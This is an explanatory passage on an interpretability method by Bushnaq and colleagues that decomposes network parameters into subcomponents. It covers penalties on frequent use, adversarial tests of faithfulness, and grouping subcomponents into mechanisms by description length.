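Another choice is how strongly to penalize subcomponents that are important on many inputs. Without this penalty, one subcomponent can combine several unrelated jobs that never occur on the same input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 small circuits in eight groups, only one of which is active at a time. Nothing in the basic method favours finding more than eight subcomponents, while the penalty on frequent use favours all 64. The researchers added this penalty partly because subcomponents in some decompositions seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one for positive and one for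 negative inputs, much like the two poles of a neuron.

The count may also be too low because the decomposition misses part of the computation. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the language model performed about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The adversary could also still change the output a great deal, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want perfect resistance to the adversary, because unused circuits in superposition add a little noise and an adversary can pick out the noise that adds up, but they don't know how much resistance to require.

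This uncertainty weakens one of Linsefors's arguments against superposition in neurons, which is that the decomposition found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than the model has neurons. If some subcomponents are missing, the true number could be higher.

### From subcomponents to mechanisms

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, often in different matrices, so counting mechanisms requires grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups by description length. If there are k groups, each use of a group costs

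log₂k + α × (number of subcomponents in the group)

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the group. The second is the length of the description of its contents, multiplied by a weight, α, that the researcher chooses. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two frequently used subcomponents, each in its own group, are important on equally many inputs. With α = 1, merging them lowers the total if the second is important on more than about 13% of the inputs where the first is. With α = 10, the threshold is about 60%. A larger α therefore gives more and smaller mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents without grouping them.

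They also note that calling the results the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms. If they do, the number of mechanisms could be well defined and still differ from the number of concepts the network represents. For example, one pair of subcomponents in the language model makes it attend to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens, so the mechanism isn't specific to any one concept. In the toy network with 50 neurons, a single outgoing component carries the results for all 100 features.
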